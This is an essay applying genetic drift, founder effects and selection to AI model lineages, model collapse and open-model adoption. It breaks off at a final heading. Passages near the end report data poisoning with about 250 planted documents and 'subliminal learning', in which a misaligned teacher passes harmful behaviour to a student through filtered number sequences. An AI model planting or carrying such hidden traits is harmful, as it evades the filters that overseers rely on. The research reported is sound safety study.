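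A model's design has many parts, and each can have its own ancestry. Nearly all companies may take one component from the same published paper while keeping their own methods for checking data. Effective population size (Ne) also depends on who learns from whom. Deffner and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 people in different kinds of social network. When links were random, Ne equalled the census size however many links there were. When a few people had far more links than everyone else, Ne was much lower. It was higher than the census size when people had similar numbers of links, mainly to close neighbours. AI research seems closest to the network with a few very well-connected members, since a handful of labs publish or leak ideas that everyone else studies.

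A high Ne doesn't guarantee variety. In another of their simulations, people disproportionately copied whichever variant was most common. Ne fell at first because people with rare variants had few imitators, then recovered almost to the census size once nearly everyone had the same variant and it no longer mattered whom anyone copied. If every AI company used the same architecture and each maintained its own version, Ne for architecture could be very high even though there would be no alternative architectures to choose from.

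Variety also depends on how often something new appears. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* gives a formula that the geneticists Motoo Kimura and James Crow developed for traits under no selection:

θ = 2 Ne μ

Here θ measures the diversity that a population eventually settles at, and μ is the chance that a copy is a new variant. If Ne is 1,000 and one copy in a thousand is a new variant, θ is 2. If Ne is only 3.6 but half of all copies are new variants, θ is 3.6. The formula is only rough when μ is that high, but a few AI lineages that change a lot in each generation could plausibly be as diverse as a much larger population whose copies rarely change.

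## Random drift in a population of few models

A variant can spread because it helps its carriers reproduce or because its carriers happen to leave more offspring. In 1962, Kimura worked out how likely a new variant is to take over when both are at work. *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* (2007) gives his result for an asexual population:

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here u is the probability of fixation, meaning that every member comes to carry the variant. N is the size of a Wright–Fisher population, and s is the selection coefficient, the variant's proportional advantage, which is negative for a harmful variant. As s approaches zero, u approaches 1/N, because each member is then equally likely to become the ancestor of everyone.

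With ten members and a 5% advantage, the top of the fraction is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 0.095, and the bottom is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632. The variant's chance of taking over is therefore 0.15.

| Effect of the variant | Chance of fixation, N = 10 | Chance of fixation, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% advantage | 0.15 | 0.095 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.000001 |
| 5% disadvantage | 0.06 | Practically zero |

In a population of a million, the advantage makes a variant about 95,000 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. In a population of ten, the variant is only 1.5 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and a harmful variant still has a 6% chance. The helpful variant is slightly more likely to take over in the small population than in the large one because it starts out as a tenth of the small population. But at the same mutation rate, a million members produce 100,000 times as many new variants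 per generation, so selection has far more variants to act on.

In a population of ten, a variant with a 5% advantage is only about 2.5 times as likely to take over as one with a 5% disadvantage, so a small population can get worse if most changes are harmful. In Spiro's experiments on AI designs, harmful changes were about five times as common as helpful ones. At that ratio, if every change had a 5% effect, about twice as many harmful changes as helpful ones would take over a population of ten. AI developers avoid much of this decline by testing changes before they adopt them.

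Kimura's formula is an approximation that, according to *Formal properties of the probability of fixation* (2013), gives an upper bound on the true chance of fixation in a Wright–Fisher population. The formula also assumes that the whole population is replaced at once, whereas AI companies release models on different dates. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (2024) extends the formula to populations that replace only a fraction ρ of their members at each step, by dividing both exponents by 2 − ρ. If one model in ten is replaced at each step, the chance of fixation becomes 0.13 for the helpful variant and 0.08 for the harmful one, so selection has even less influence.

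Selection can weaken further when a few parents leave most of the offspring. In a large Wright–Fisher population, halving a small advantage halves the chance of fixation. *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions* (2021) finds that the chance can fall much faster when offspring numbers are this unequal. For one degree of inequality covered by its formula, halving the advantage cuts the chance to a quarter.

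If a neutral variant starts in one member of a population of ten and takes over by drift, it needs about 19 generations on average, or more than three and a half years at 70 days per release. Drift between companies is even slower if each company only replaces its own model. Within a company, however, one choice of parent model can spread an accidental trait to the whole line.

### The drift barrier

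Selection is weak relative to drift when a variant's selective effect, s, is well below 1/Ne, where Ne is the effective population size. With an Ne of ten, this threshold is 10%, so chance strongly influences the fate of a variant with a 5% effect. The same effect would be far above the threshold in almost any bacterial population. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* describes it as a central principle of evolutionary genetics that selection can't remove a harmful variant unless its disadvantage is greater than the strength of drift.

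Under the biologist Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis, random drift limits how far selection can improve a trait. Each improvement tends to matter less than the last. Once the next one would raise fitness by less than about 1/Ne, selection can no longer reliably favour it, and the trait stops improving even if something better is physically possible. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* concludes that populations under identical selection and mutation can have different average traits simply because their Ne differs.

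The best evidence comes from mutation rates. Most mutations are harmful, so selection should favour more accurate copying of DNA, and larger populations should get closer to perfect accuracy. According to *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*, mutation rates fall roughly in proportion as Ne rises, across a 1,000-fold range. *Wanted* reports a close fit across cellular life, with an r² of about 0.8 (a perfect fit would be 1).

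That fit doesn't prove that drift stops the improvement. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimated where the barrier should be for several species and found that mutation rates were more than 3,000 times the barrier in brewer's yeast, about 2,000 times in *E. coli* and more than 100 times in fruit flies. If those estimates are right, something else keeps mutation rates high. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* also casts doubt on whether the hypothesis explains differences among mammals, or even among vertebrates, whose Ne varies much less.

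For AI, the hypothesis suggests that competition between whole models is a poor way to accumulate small improvements. With an Ne of 3.6, as in the earlier example of six unequal parents, the threshold would be 28%. Few changes to a model's design would give it 28% more successors. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a change on its own, which natural selection can't do.

Random variation also limits which improvements engineers can detect, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) repeated the training of a model with 300 million weights, changing only its starting weights and the order of its data. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had a standard deviation of about 0.008. If a new method lowers the loss by 0.005 and engineers train one model with each method, the worse method will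 have the lower loss about a third of the time. With 16 models per method, it will have the lower average loss only about 4% of the time. A company can't afford to train 16 flagships for each comparison, but it can train 16 small models and hope that the result holds for large ones.

### Traits that could spread by chance

Some design choices are arbitrary. For example, a model can answer a two-option question with "yes" or "no", or with "1" or "2", and neither convention is obviously better. Whichever one a successful company uses could spread to other models without giving them any advantage.

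A choice that was neutral at first can matter later. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, taught pairs of language models opposite conventions for ambiguous questions and then merged their weights. Each parent scored between 0.23 and 0.25 on those questions under its own convention, but the three merged models scored only 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16. Merging worked well when the models had learned different skills that did not conflict. Two lines that drift towards different conventions could therefore lose the ability to combine.

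When people choose a model for one trait, they also get its other traits. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Developers make reward models by further training a language model. Even when this further training was identical, reward models made from Meta's Llama consistently favoured what psychologists call agency (qualities such as competence and independence), while those made from Google's Gemma favoured communion (qualities such as warmth). A developer who picks Llama for its performance would also get its preference for agency, probably without knowing it.

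Chance affects a model most directly through the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured the seed's effects by comparing ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size used the same design and text but different seeds.

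Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly depended on the seed, but models trained with different seeds often gave different answers to the same question. Their agreement was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a test with four options and evenly spread answers, two models with that kappa would give the same answer to about 63% of questions. In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, the loss suddenly jumped and accuracy suffered.

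The seed sometimes affects a measured ability much more. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models to add numbers and tested them on longer sums than those in their training data. At many model sizes, models that differed only in their seed fell into two groups, one good at the longer sums and one bad.

Seed effects may shrink as models grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models with different seeds first became more alike, then diverged, then slowly became more alike again. The last phase was faster in larger models and never occurred in smaller ones. The models remained less consistent on rare words than on common ones. The largest set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention is ten models with 7 billion weights. These are far smaller than frontier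 models, so nobody outside the companies can say how much a frontier model depends on its seed.

A seed effect is drift only if later models inherit it. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that some biases in a model's random starting weights remain faintly detectable after training, and a fine-tuned copy could inherit them. A new flagship that starts from fresh random weights doesn't inherit its predecessor's seed effects unless training data or design choices carry them over. For example, engineers might copy a setting that worked well only because of a lucky seed.

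### What selection leaves to chance

Developers may select so strongly for capability that drift matters only for traits they don't measure. Drift does seem to matter little for capability itself. If a company always builds on the candidate with the best scores, it will choose a much more capable model every time, however few candidates there are. The seed also made little difference to average accuracy in PolyPythias, so chance had little variation to act on. A company would have noticed and discarded the two failed runs.

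But the unmeasured traits can be important. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) trained image classifiers with different random seeds and found that models with similar scores on ordinary tests could differ substantially on stress tests, such as recognising corrupted images. It found the same problem in two medical imaging systems intended for real use. A hospital that chose among such models by ordinary test scores would have left reliability under unusual conditions to chance. Stronger selection on those scores wouldn't help, because they don't distinguish the reliable models from the others.

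Measuring a trait helps only if the measurement is reliable. In PolyPythias, scores on gender bias tests varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that most of this variation came from unreliable tests. If so, a developer who chose the model with the lowest score might be choosing almost at random.

Developers have one advantage over natural selection because they can start measuring a trait after it has spread. If users complain that every new model is too eager to agree with them, engineers can write a test for this and retrain the model. A population of bacteria in which a harmful variant has reached fixation cannot recover until a new mutation arises. Drift in AI models is therefore likely to last longest in traits that nobody minds and those that appear only in rare situations.

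### Drift in training data

When a model trains on another model's output, it trains on only a finite sample of what the first model could have produced. Rare facts and phrases may be missing from that sample. If later models train on each other's output, the losses accumulate, and researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, credit early work from 2024 by Shumailov and colleagues and by Alemohammad and colleagues with showing that the rare parts of a model's output disappear first and that quality declines afterwards. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that adding each generation's output to the existing data, instead of replacing that data, can avoid collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a later result that this method works only under certain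 mathematical conditions.

Gilestro extends an earlier comparison between model collapse and genetic drift. He represents a model's knowledge as a list of items, such as facts or abilities, each with a probability. To make a child model, he draws n samples from the parent and sets the child's probabilities to the frequencies in those samples. This is the Wright–Fisher process with training samples, rather than models, as the members of the population. The population can therefore be very large even when only one model is trained on the output of one other.

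He measures diversity by H, the probability that two items drawn at random are different. With no other source of data, it shrinks as in any Wright–Fisher population, so its expected value after t generations is

H_t = H_0 (1 − 1/n)^t

With 200 samples per generation, random drift removes half the diversity in about 138 generations. With a million samples, this takes about 693,000 generations. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, so even though neighbouring tokens are far from independent, chance alone should take an extremely long time to reduce the models' overall diversity. Rare items are more vulnerable, because an item expected to appear once on average in the sample has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

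### Counting real samples

Gilestro then added m samples of real data to each generation. Diversity no longer fell to zero but settled at a stable level. When the real samples are a small minority, that level is approximately

H = H* × 2m / (2m + 1)

where H* is the diversity of the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve 95%. The formula doesn't contain n, so ten real samples have the same effect in a training set of 200 as in one of 2 million. What matters is the number of real samples, not their share.

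Ten real samples preserve as much diversity in a large training set as in a small one. They make up a smaller share of the large set, so they restore diversity more slowly, but drift is weaker by the same factor. Similarly, conservation biologists' rule for small animal populations is that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a population from becoming too isolated, whatever its size.

The rule gives the level at which diversity eventually settles, which can take many generations to reach. In Gilestro's model, getting most of the way there takes roughly n / (2m + 1) generations. With ten real samples, that is about ten generations for a training set of 200, but about 95,000 for one of 2 million. A line of AI models only a handful of generations long would therefore stay close to its original diversity, whatever the eventual level, because its training sets are large.

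Protecting a particular rare item takes much more real data. If the item makes up one in 10,000 real samples, a developer needs about 10,000 real samples per generation to have a 63% chance of including it at least once. The samples also have to be about the right subject. In one simulation, Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics. Using all the real data on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, but spreading the same amount across all ten topics preserved only 7%.

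Gilestro sees the same pattern in work on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text in a model's training data. About 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest models trained on about 20 times as much data as the smallest. Many studies instead report the share of real data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, found that an image-style generator stayed stable when 90% of its data was fresh. If the training set stays the same size, the share and the number of real examples rise together, so the experiment can't show which one matters.

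Trained networks can lose diversity more slowly or more quickly than the drift model predicts. Gilestro's sequence networks lost it more slowly because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. They also looked less degraded than they were, because a network could still produce every item but in the wrong proportions. An image network concentrated on the most common images and so lost diversity more quickly. Trained only on its own images of digits, it went from 30 kinds of digit to one within 15 generations. It needed about 10% real data to keep all 30, whereas about 5% kept nearly all the diversity in the drift model. Gilestro suggests treating a real network as Wright–Fisher drift plus a measurable bias.

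### Public text

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, applied the same idea to public text, where people and models publish writing that later models learn from. He used models that predict the next word by counting which words followed the previous few in their training text. These are far simpler than modern language models, but he could calculate their behaviour exactly.

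Riis gives two versions of how new text replaces old text, and their formulas are easy to confuse. In both, α is the share of text replaced each generation, and p is a word's current frequency.

| | Main-text model | Appendix model |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A new batch of M words replaces a share α of the text | The text has M words; a random (1 − α)M stay and the model redraws αM |
| Variance of the word's next frequency | α²p(1 − p)/M | About α(2 − α)p(1 − p)/M |
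| Chance of loss in one generation | (1 − p)^M that the new batch lacks the word | About αe^(−α) that the text loses a word with one copy |

If the model replaces all the text (α = 1), the two versions agree and both are the Wright–Fisher process. If it replaces a quarter, the variance is seven times as large in the appendix version as in the main-text version. The appendix version's smaller batch of new text, M/4 words instead of M, would alone make the variance four times as large. The rest comes from the old text, because the appendix version keeps a random sample of it, while the main-text version keeps every word at its previous frequency.

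Two other results apply only to the appendix model. Its effective population size is M / [2α(2 − α)]. Riis uses the convention for organisms with two copies of each gene, so this figure must be doubled to compare it with the other values of Ne given here. A word with k copies eventually disappears with probability 1 − k/M, whatever the value of α. Replacing less text at a time delays the loss without making it less likely. The word's chance of taking over the whole text is k/M, which for a single copy matches the 1/M in Kimura's formula for a neutral variant.

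Riis also ran the appendix version on the writings of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using the previous two words to predict the next. After 12 generations of full replacement, 47% of Doyle's vocabulary survived, 45% of Austen's and 41% of Darwin's. Only 17% to 21% of three-word phrases survived. When the model replaced half the text in each generation, more than 80% of each author's vocabulary remained.

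These losses are probably larger than a modern language model would cause. Riis's models assign zero probability to words they have never seen, so a lost word can't come back. His text collections are also tiny by AI standards, at 356,000 to 4 million words. In addition, people choose what to publish. When Riis added rules that rewarded quality, correctness or novelty, the text kept structure that unfiltered copying would have destroyed.

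### Changes that chance doesn't explain

Drift has no preferred direction. If researchers repeat an experiment in which only drift acts, some words should become more common in one run and less common in another. A change that goes the same way in every run needs an explanation other than drift.

Liu and Han ran such an experiment with eight small language models from six organisations. In each generation, every model wrote some text, and the researchers retrained all eight from their original weights on a shared pool of 2,100 texts. When each model contributed equally, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand over five generations, but the models didn't start repeating themselves. When Liu and Han repeated the experiment with different random seeds, the text changed in almost exactly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.993, where 1 is identical). They call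 this change drift, but most of it can't be drift in the biological sense, which is random. The models seem to share a bias that grows as they learn from one another.

Real data is a weaker remedy for bias than for drift. In one version of Liu and Han's experiment, a quarter of the pool was human writing, or about 525 texts per generation. That many real samples should preserve more than 99.9% of the diversity by Gilestro's formula, yet the models' style still changed in the same direction, only more slowly. The results are compatible because Gilestro's formula describes variety lost through sampling, while Liu and Han measured a shift in the average.

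Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, found a similar shift in images. They repeatedly fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures. How the pictures degraded depended largely on the setting that controls how closely they follow the written prompt. Low values made the pictures blurry, and high values exaggerated certain features and colours. Even with 90% real images in every round, a standard measure of the distance from the original pictures doubled within six rounds. Yoon and colleagues explain this as selection, because the setting favours some kinds of picture in each round.

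Whether models change through drift or through a shared bias affects how alike they will become. If several companies trained on model-written text and only drift were at work, each company's models would lose different rare words and facts, and people could recover many of them from a competitor's models. A shared bias would change all the companies' models in the same way, so having more companies would give much less protection.

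## Founder effects and accidents in which lineages persist

Drift changes a population a little in every generation, but an accident at its founding can have much longer-lasting effects. Around 1814, a small group of British colonists settled on Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic. One of them apparently carried a rare gene variant that causes blindness in people who inherit it from both parents. In 1961, researchers tested 232 islanders and found four with the disease, about 70 times the worldwide rate.

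A founder effect occurs when a population starts with very few members and their accidental traits persist. If 1 in 100 people carries a variant, there is an 86% chance that a random group of 15 founders includes no carriers. But if one founder carries it, the variant starts in 1 person in 15.

Historical contingency is a different process, in which an early event changes which outcomes a population can reach later. It can happen in large populations too. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that it can happen when the effect of one mutation depends on another. If mutation B helps only bacteria that already have mutation A, selection can't favour B in a population that never acquired A.

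People also use "contingency" to mean unpredictability. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* distinguishes dependence on an earlier state from unpredictability, where the same state leads to different outcomes. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding "life's tape" and letting it run again to see whether the outcome would differ. Biologists can do this with microbes by freezing a population and reviving it years later.

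### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day his group moves 1% of each population into fresh broth, where it grows 100-fold in about 6.6 generations, and they freeze a sample every 500 generations. The broth contains glucose as food, but also citrate, which ordinary *E. coli* can't use when oxygen is present.

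The populations then changed in many of the same ways. All twelve evolved larger cells and lost the ability to live on a sugar called ribose. By generation 50,000, they were on average about 70% fitter than their ancestor. But only six had evolved much higher mutation rates, and only one had evolved the ability to use citrate. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that this ability took 15 years to evolve, and that after 30 years no other population had it.

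Citrate use might have needed either an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any population, or an ordinary mutation that works only after certain others. In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by reviving frozen samples from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. Citrate use evolved 17 times in three sets of replays, always from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. In the first set, it evolved in 4 of 72 populations. The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Some earlier mutation had evidently made citrate use more likely, though still rare.

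Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde doubt that this history was necessary. In 2016, their group obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants within 12 to 100 generations by growing *E. coli* in conditions that directly rewarded citrate use. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), they again question whether the long wait in Lenski's experiment is good evidence of contingency. The two sets of results are compatible, because earlier mutations changed the odds of evolving citrate use under Lenski's daily routine, but the odds were good from the start in the 2016 conditions. How much history matters can therefore depend on the environment.

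The citrate population later lost a lineage, probably through another accident. Bacteria that couldn't use citrate had lived beside those that could for more than 10,000 generations before dying out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, expected that the citrate users had outcompeted the non-users. They replayed 500 generations from each of two frozen samples, with 20 copies of each, and the non-users survived in all 40. When reintroduced, non-users could even reinvade the population that had lost them. They had also been too numerous for ordinary drift to be a likely cause. Turner and her colleagues concluded that something had probably gone wrong in the laboratory.

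The survivors' rivals died out the first time but did perfectly well in the replays. Without the replays, the original outcome would have looked like strong evidence that selection had favored better lineages.

### Increasing returns and the hardware lottery

Technologies can also win by accident. In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur described how this happens when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, a property economists call increasing returns. For example, a popular computer system attracts more software, which attracts more users.

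Suppose users choose between technologies A and B one at a time. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but anyone will choose the other technology once it is six users ahead. The lead goes up and down at random until, after 36 users on average, one technology gets six ahead, and then everyone chooses it. Neither technology was better, so the winner depended only on which users happened to choose first.

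Merit improves the odds without settling the matter. If a share p of users prefers A, and users switch at a lead of k, then

chance that B wins = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

If 60% of users prefer A and users switch at a lead of six (k = 6), B still wins 8% of the time. If increasing returns are twice as strong, so that users switch at a lead of three, B wins 23% of the time. Stronger increasing returns therefore make an accidental winner more likely.

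Founder effects are harder to prove in real cases. A common example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived because typists had already learned it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for a better keyboard was poor. A technology can dominate for a long time because it had a head start or because it is good enough, and its market share looks the same either way.

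In 2020, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described a related problem in AI that she called the hardware lottery. A research idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers knew the main methods for training deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the methods became widely used only after people began running them on graphics processors, chips designed for video games. In Hooker's example, a Google system learned to recognise cats in 2012 using 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors.

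The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, may have benefited in the same way. It can process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits graphics processors, whereas the recurrent networks it replaced had to process them in order. Chip companies have since designed hardware specifically for transformers, so a rival design now has to compete on machines built for them. The transformer's success on these machines is therefore weak evidence about how a rival would have done on others, though the transformer isn't necessarily inferior.

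### The most popular open base models

Open models leave much better records of descent than private ones because people who adapt them usually name the base model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and counted new derivatives, such as fine-tuned versions. It left out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that people had only repackaged to run on their own computers.

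| Family | Highest monthly share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | 57%, December 2023 | No more than 4% |
| Meta's Llama (US) | 44%, August 2024 | 11% |
| Alibaba's Qwen (China) | 69%, February 2026 | 69% |

Qwen had 1% of new derivatives in January 2024, but its total downloads passed Llama's in September 2025 and reached 942 million by March 2026, compared with Llama's 476 million. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, Qwen models had about 2.05 billion downloads from Hugging Face, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to 王 (2026), in *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell*.

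Hugging Face's August report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) puts the total at more than 170,000 by the end of November. Steady growth at the earlier rate would produce about that many, so Qwen's lead doesn't depend on a burst of interest after one launch.

If we treat each family as a single parent, the February shares give an effective population size of about two. This overstates the concentration somewhat, because Qwen is a family of several hundred models. Even so, an accidental trait in a popular Qwen model could reach thousands of descendants, some of them large. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026) reports that most US open models with more than 100 billion weights released between January and July 2026 were adapted from Chinese models. Some of these adaptations only changed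 the file format or fitted the model to particular chips, so not all of them are meaningfully new models.

Downloads look much less concentrated if the count includes image, speech and other models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. It counted at most one download per user per day and, for much of the analysis, only models less than a year old. Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply as thousands of independent developers began adapting image generators. Concentration started rising again in 2025, but in this count DeepSeek and Qwen together had only 14% of downloads in the year to August 2025, with DeepSeek ahead.

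Longpre and colleagues excluded older models because automated software keeps downloading them. For example, a popular program for running language models regularly downloads Meta's small OPT-125M model for automated tests, though hardly anyone uses it for anything else. A lineage can persist in download statistics, and in a sense on people's computers, because an engineer once wrote its name into a script.

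### Quality, size, licence and timing

Better models do attract more users. Lambert and Brand argue that even a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to choose whichever model is best. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3, then the best Chinese open model, overtook the best US one on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. But most people who adapted models chose Qwen.

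Model size probably explains much of this. Qwen comes in many sizes, including models small enough to run on a laptop, whereas DeepSeek's best models have hundreds of billions of weights and are expensive to fine-tune. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Qwen has 44% of downloads in that range, and DeepSeek has 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion weights. In mid-2025, more than 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, compared with 27,000 for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

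Qwen also does well against models of the same size. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. Two months after release, Qwen3.5-4B had 4.1 times as many downloads as that model, and the 35-billion-weight version had 8.8 times as many as the tenth model in its own class. Qwen's wide range of sizes therefore can't be the only reason for its popularity. A familiar name may have helped each new model.

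A permissive licence helps, but doesn't seem to be decisive either. Qwen uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and sell the models with few conditions (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Llama's licence has more conditions, and Llama 4's requires derivatives to have "Llama" in their names. However, DeepSeek's licence is as permissive as Qwen's, and Mistral 7B also used Apache 2.0 when Mistral lost its lead.

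Timing is the hardest factor to separate from the others. Qwen's lasting rise began with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, when Llama was near its peak. Llama 4 and Qwen3 both came out in April 2025, and Meta released few open models over the following year. Llama's decline could be due to a disappointing model, the lack of a quick replacement, or both.

Increasing returns also affect which lineages persist. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes a cycle in which more developers lead to more derivatives, which attract more developers. This cycle is weaker than the one in the example of technologies A and B, or Mistral would still lead. The lead changed hands twice in about two years, probably because someone starting a new project can choose a new base model without giving up much.

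Users who only send requests to a model can switch even faster. Llama's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% by January 2026. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026. People who have built tools and datasets around a model have more reason to stay with it.

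Mistral, Llama and Qwen are all transformers that learn to predict the next token, so their basic design survived even as the leading companies changed.

### Subliminal learning

A founder's traits can also spread through text unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues, who trained student models on number sequences from a teacher model, call this subliminal learning. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training, and more than 60% of the time after training on numbers from a teacher that had been told to love owls.

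Harmful behavior also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned another teacher on insecure computer code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. When asked a set of neutral questions, the student trained on this filtered output still gave harmful answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

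The trait usually passed only between models with the same base. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pick up its preferences. The numbers reflect small differences in the teacher's weights, which affect a student in the same way only if its weights are very similar. The trait therefore doesn't seem to be encoded in a form that every model could learn.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a simple version of this. Suppose that the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + d, where d is a small change that produces the trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's output responds to small changes in its weights. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. The movement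 in the direction of d is proportional to

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the trait's direction, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from unrelated weights, d is not small and the argument fails.

The proof covers one small training step, but real training involves many larger ones. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later found the effect in a small Gemma model too, but changes as slight as rewording the prompts could suppress it. If the effect mainly occurs in models trained with LoRA, a small add-on to the weights, ordinary retraining might not pass on hidden traits at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether the GPT results depended on LoRA.

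If subliminal learning happens in ordinary training, it would strengthen founder effects within a model family. A developer might fine-tune one copy of a Qwen model on text from another copy and pass on a trait that no filter could find. The same text should have little hidden effect on Llama or on a Qwen model of a different size, because those models have different weights. Training a new flagship from random weights would also prevent this hidden transfer, though the new model could still learn any trait visible in the text.

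### Convergence between models

Evidence also suggests that models from different founders become alike in some ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if their designs and training data differ. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A model represents each word or image as a long list of numbers, and researchers can measure how similar two models' representations are by comparing which items each model places close together.

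For example, researchers might give two models the same 1,000 pictures and find each picture's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If four of the ten neighbours match on average, the overlap is 40%, compared with about 1% by chance. Text models can be compared in the same way using captions of the pictures. Huh and colleagues found that better language models tended to have more overlap with image models.

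Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested whether some of the measured similarity between models was an illusion in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Researchers often compare each layer of one model with each layer of another and report the best match. Larger models have more layers, so there are more pairs to choose from. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, but two with 48 layers each offer 2,304, so the best match will tend to be higher even if the models have nothing in common. They estimated this effect by shuffling the items, which destroys any real match, and measuring the similarity again.

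*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that, after this correction, three measures of overall similarity no longer rose much with model size, but three measures of shared neighbours still did. Larger models increasingly placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not become much more alike. For example, two models might both place "cat" near "dog" but at different distances.

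Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction itself can remove the rise in overall similarity when it is applied to the best match across layers, so they regard wider convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no agreement on what the models are converging to. Agreement about neighbours has held up best under testing, and it suggests that much of what a model learns about the world doesn't depend on its founder.

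However, convergence of this kind is weak evidence of shared preferences. Two models can both place "honest" near "truthful" and still differ in how often they tell the truth. Christian and colleagues' reward models, for example, had different values depending on whether they came from Llama or Gemma. Convergence may therefore be strong for facts about the world and weak for arbitrary habits, which are the traits most likely to come from a founder.

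Similar models may also have learned from the same sources. Biologists have to separate features that evolved independently from those inherited from a common ancestor, and AI researchers have the same problem. Agreement between a text model and an image model is better evidence of independent convergence than agreement between two chatbots, because the first pair's training data differ more. Spiro's counts of reinvented design features would also support convergence if the inventors worked independently.

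### How to tell accident from merit

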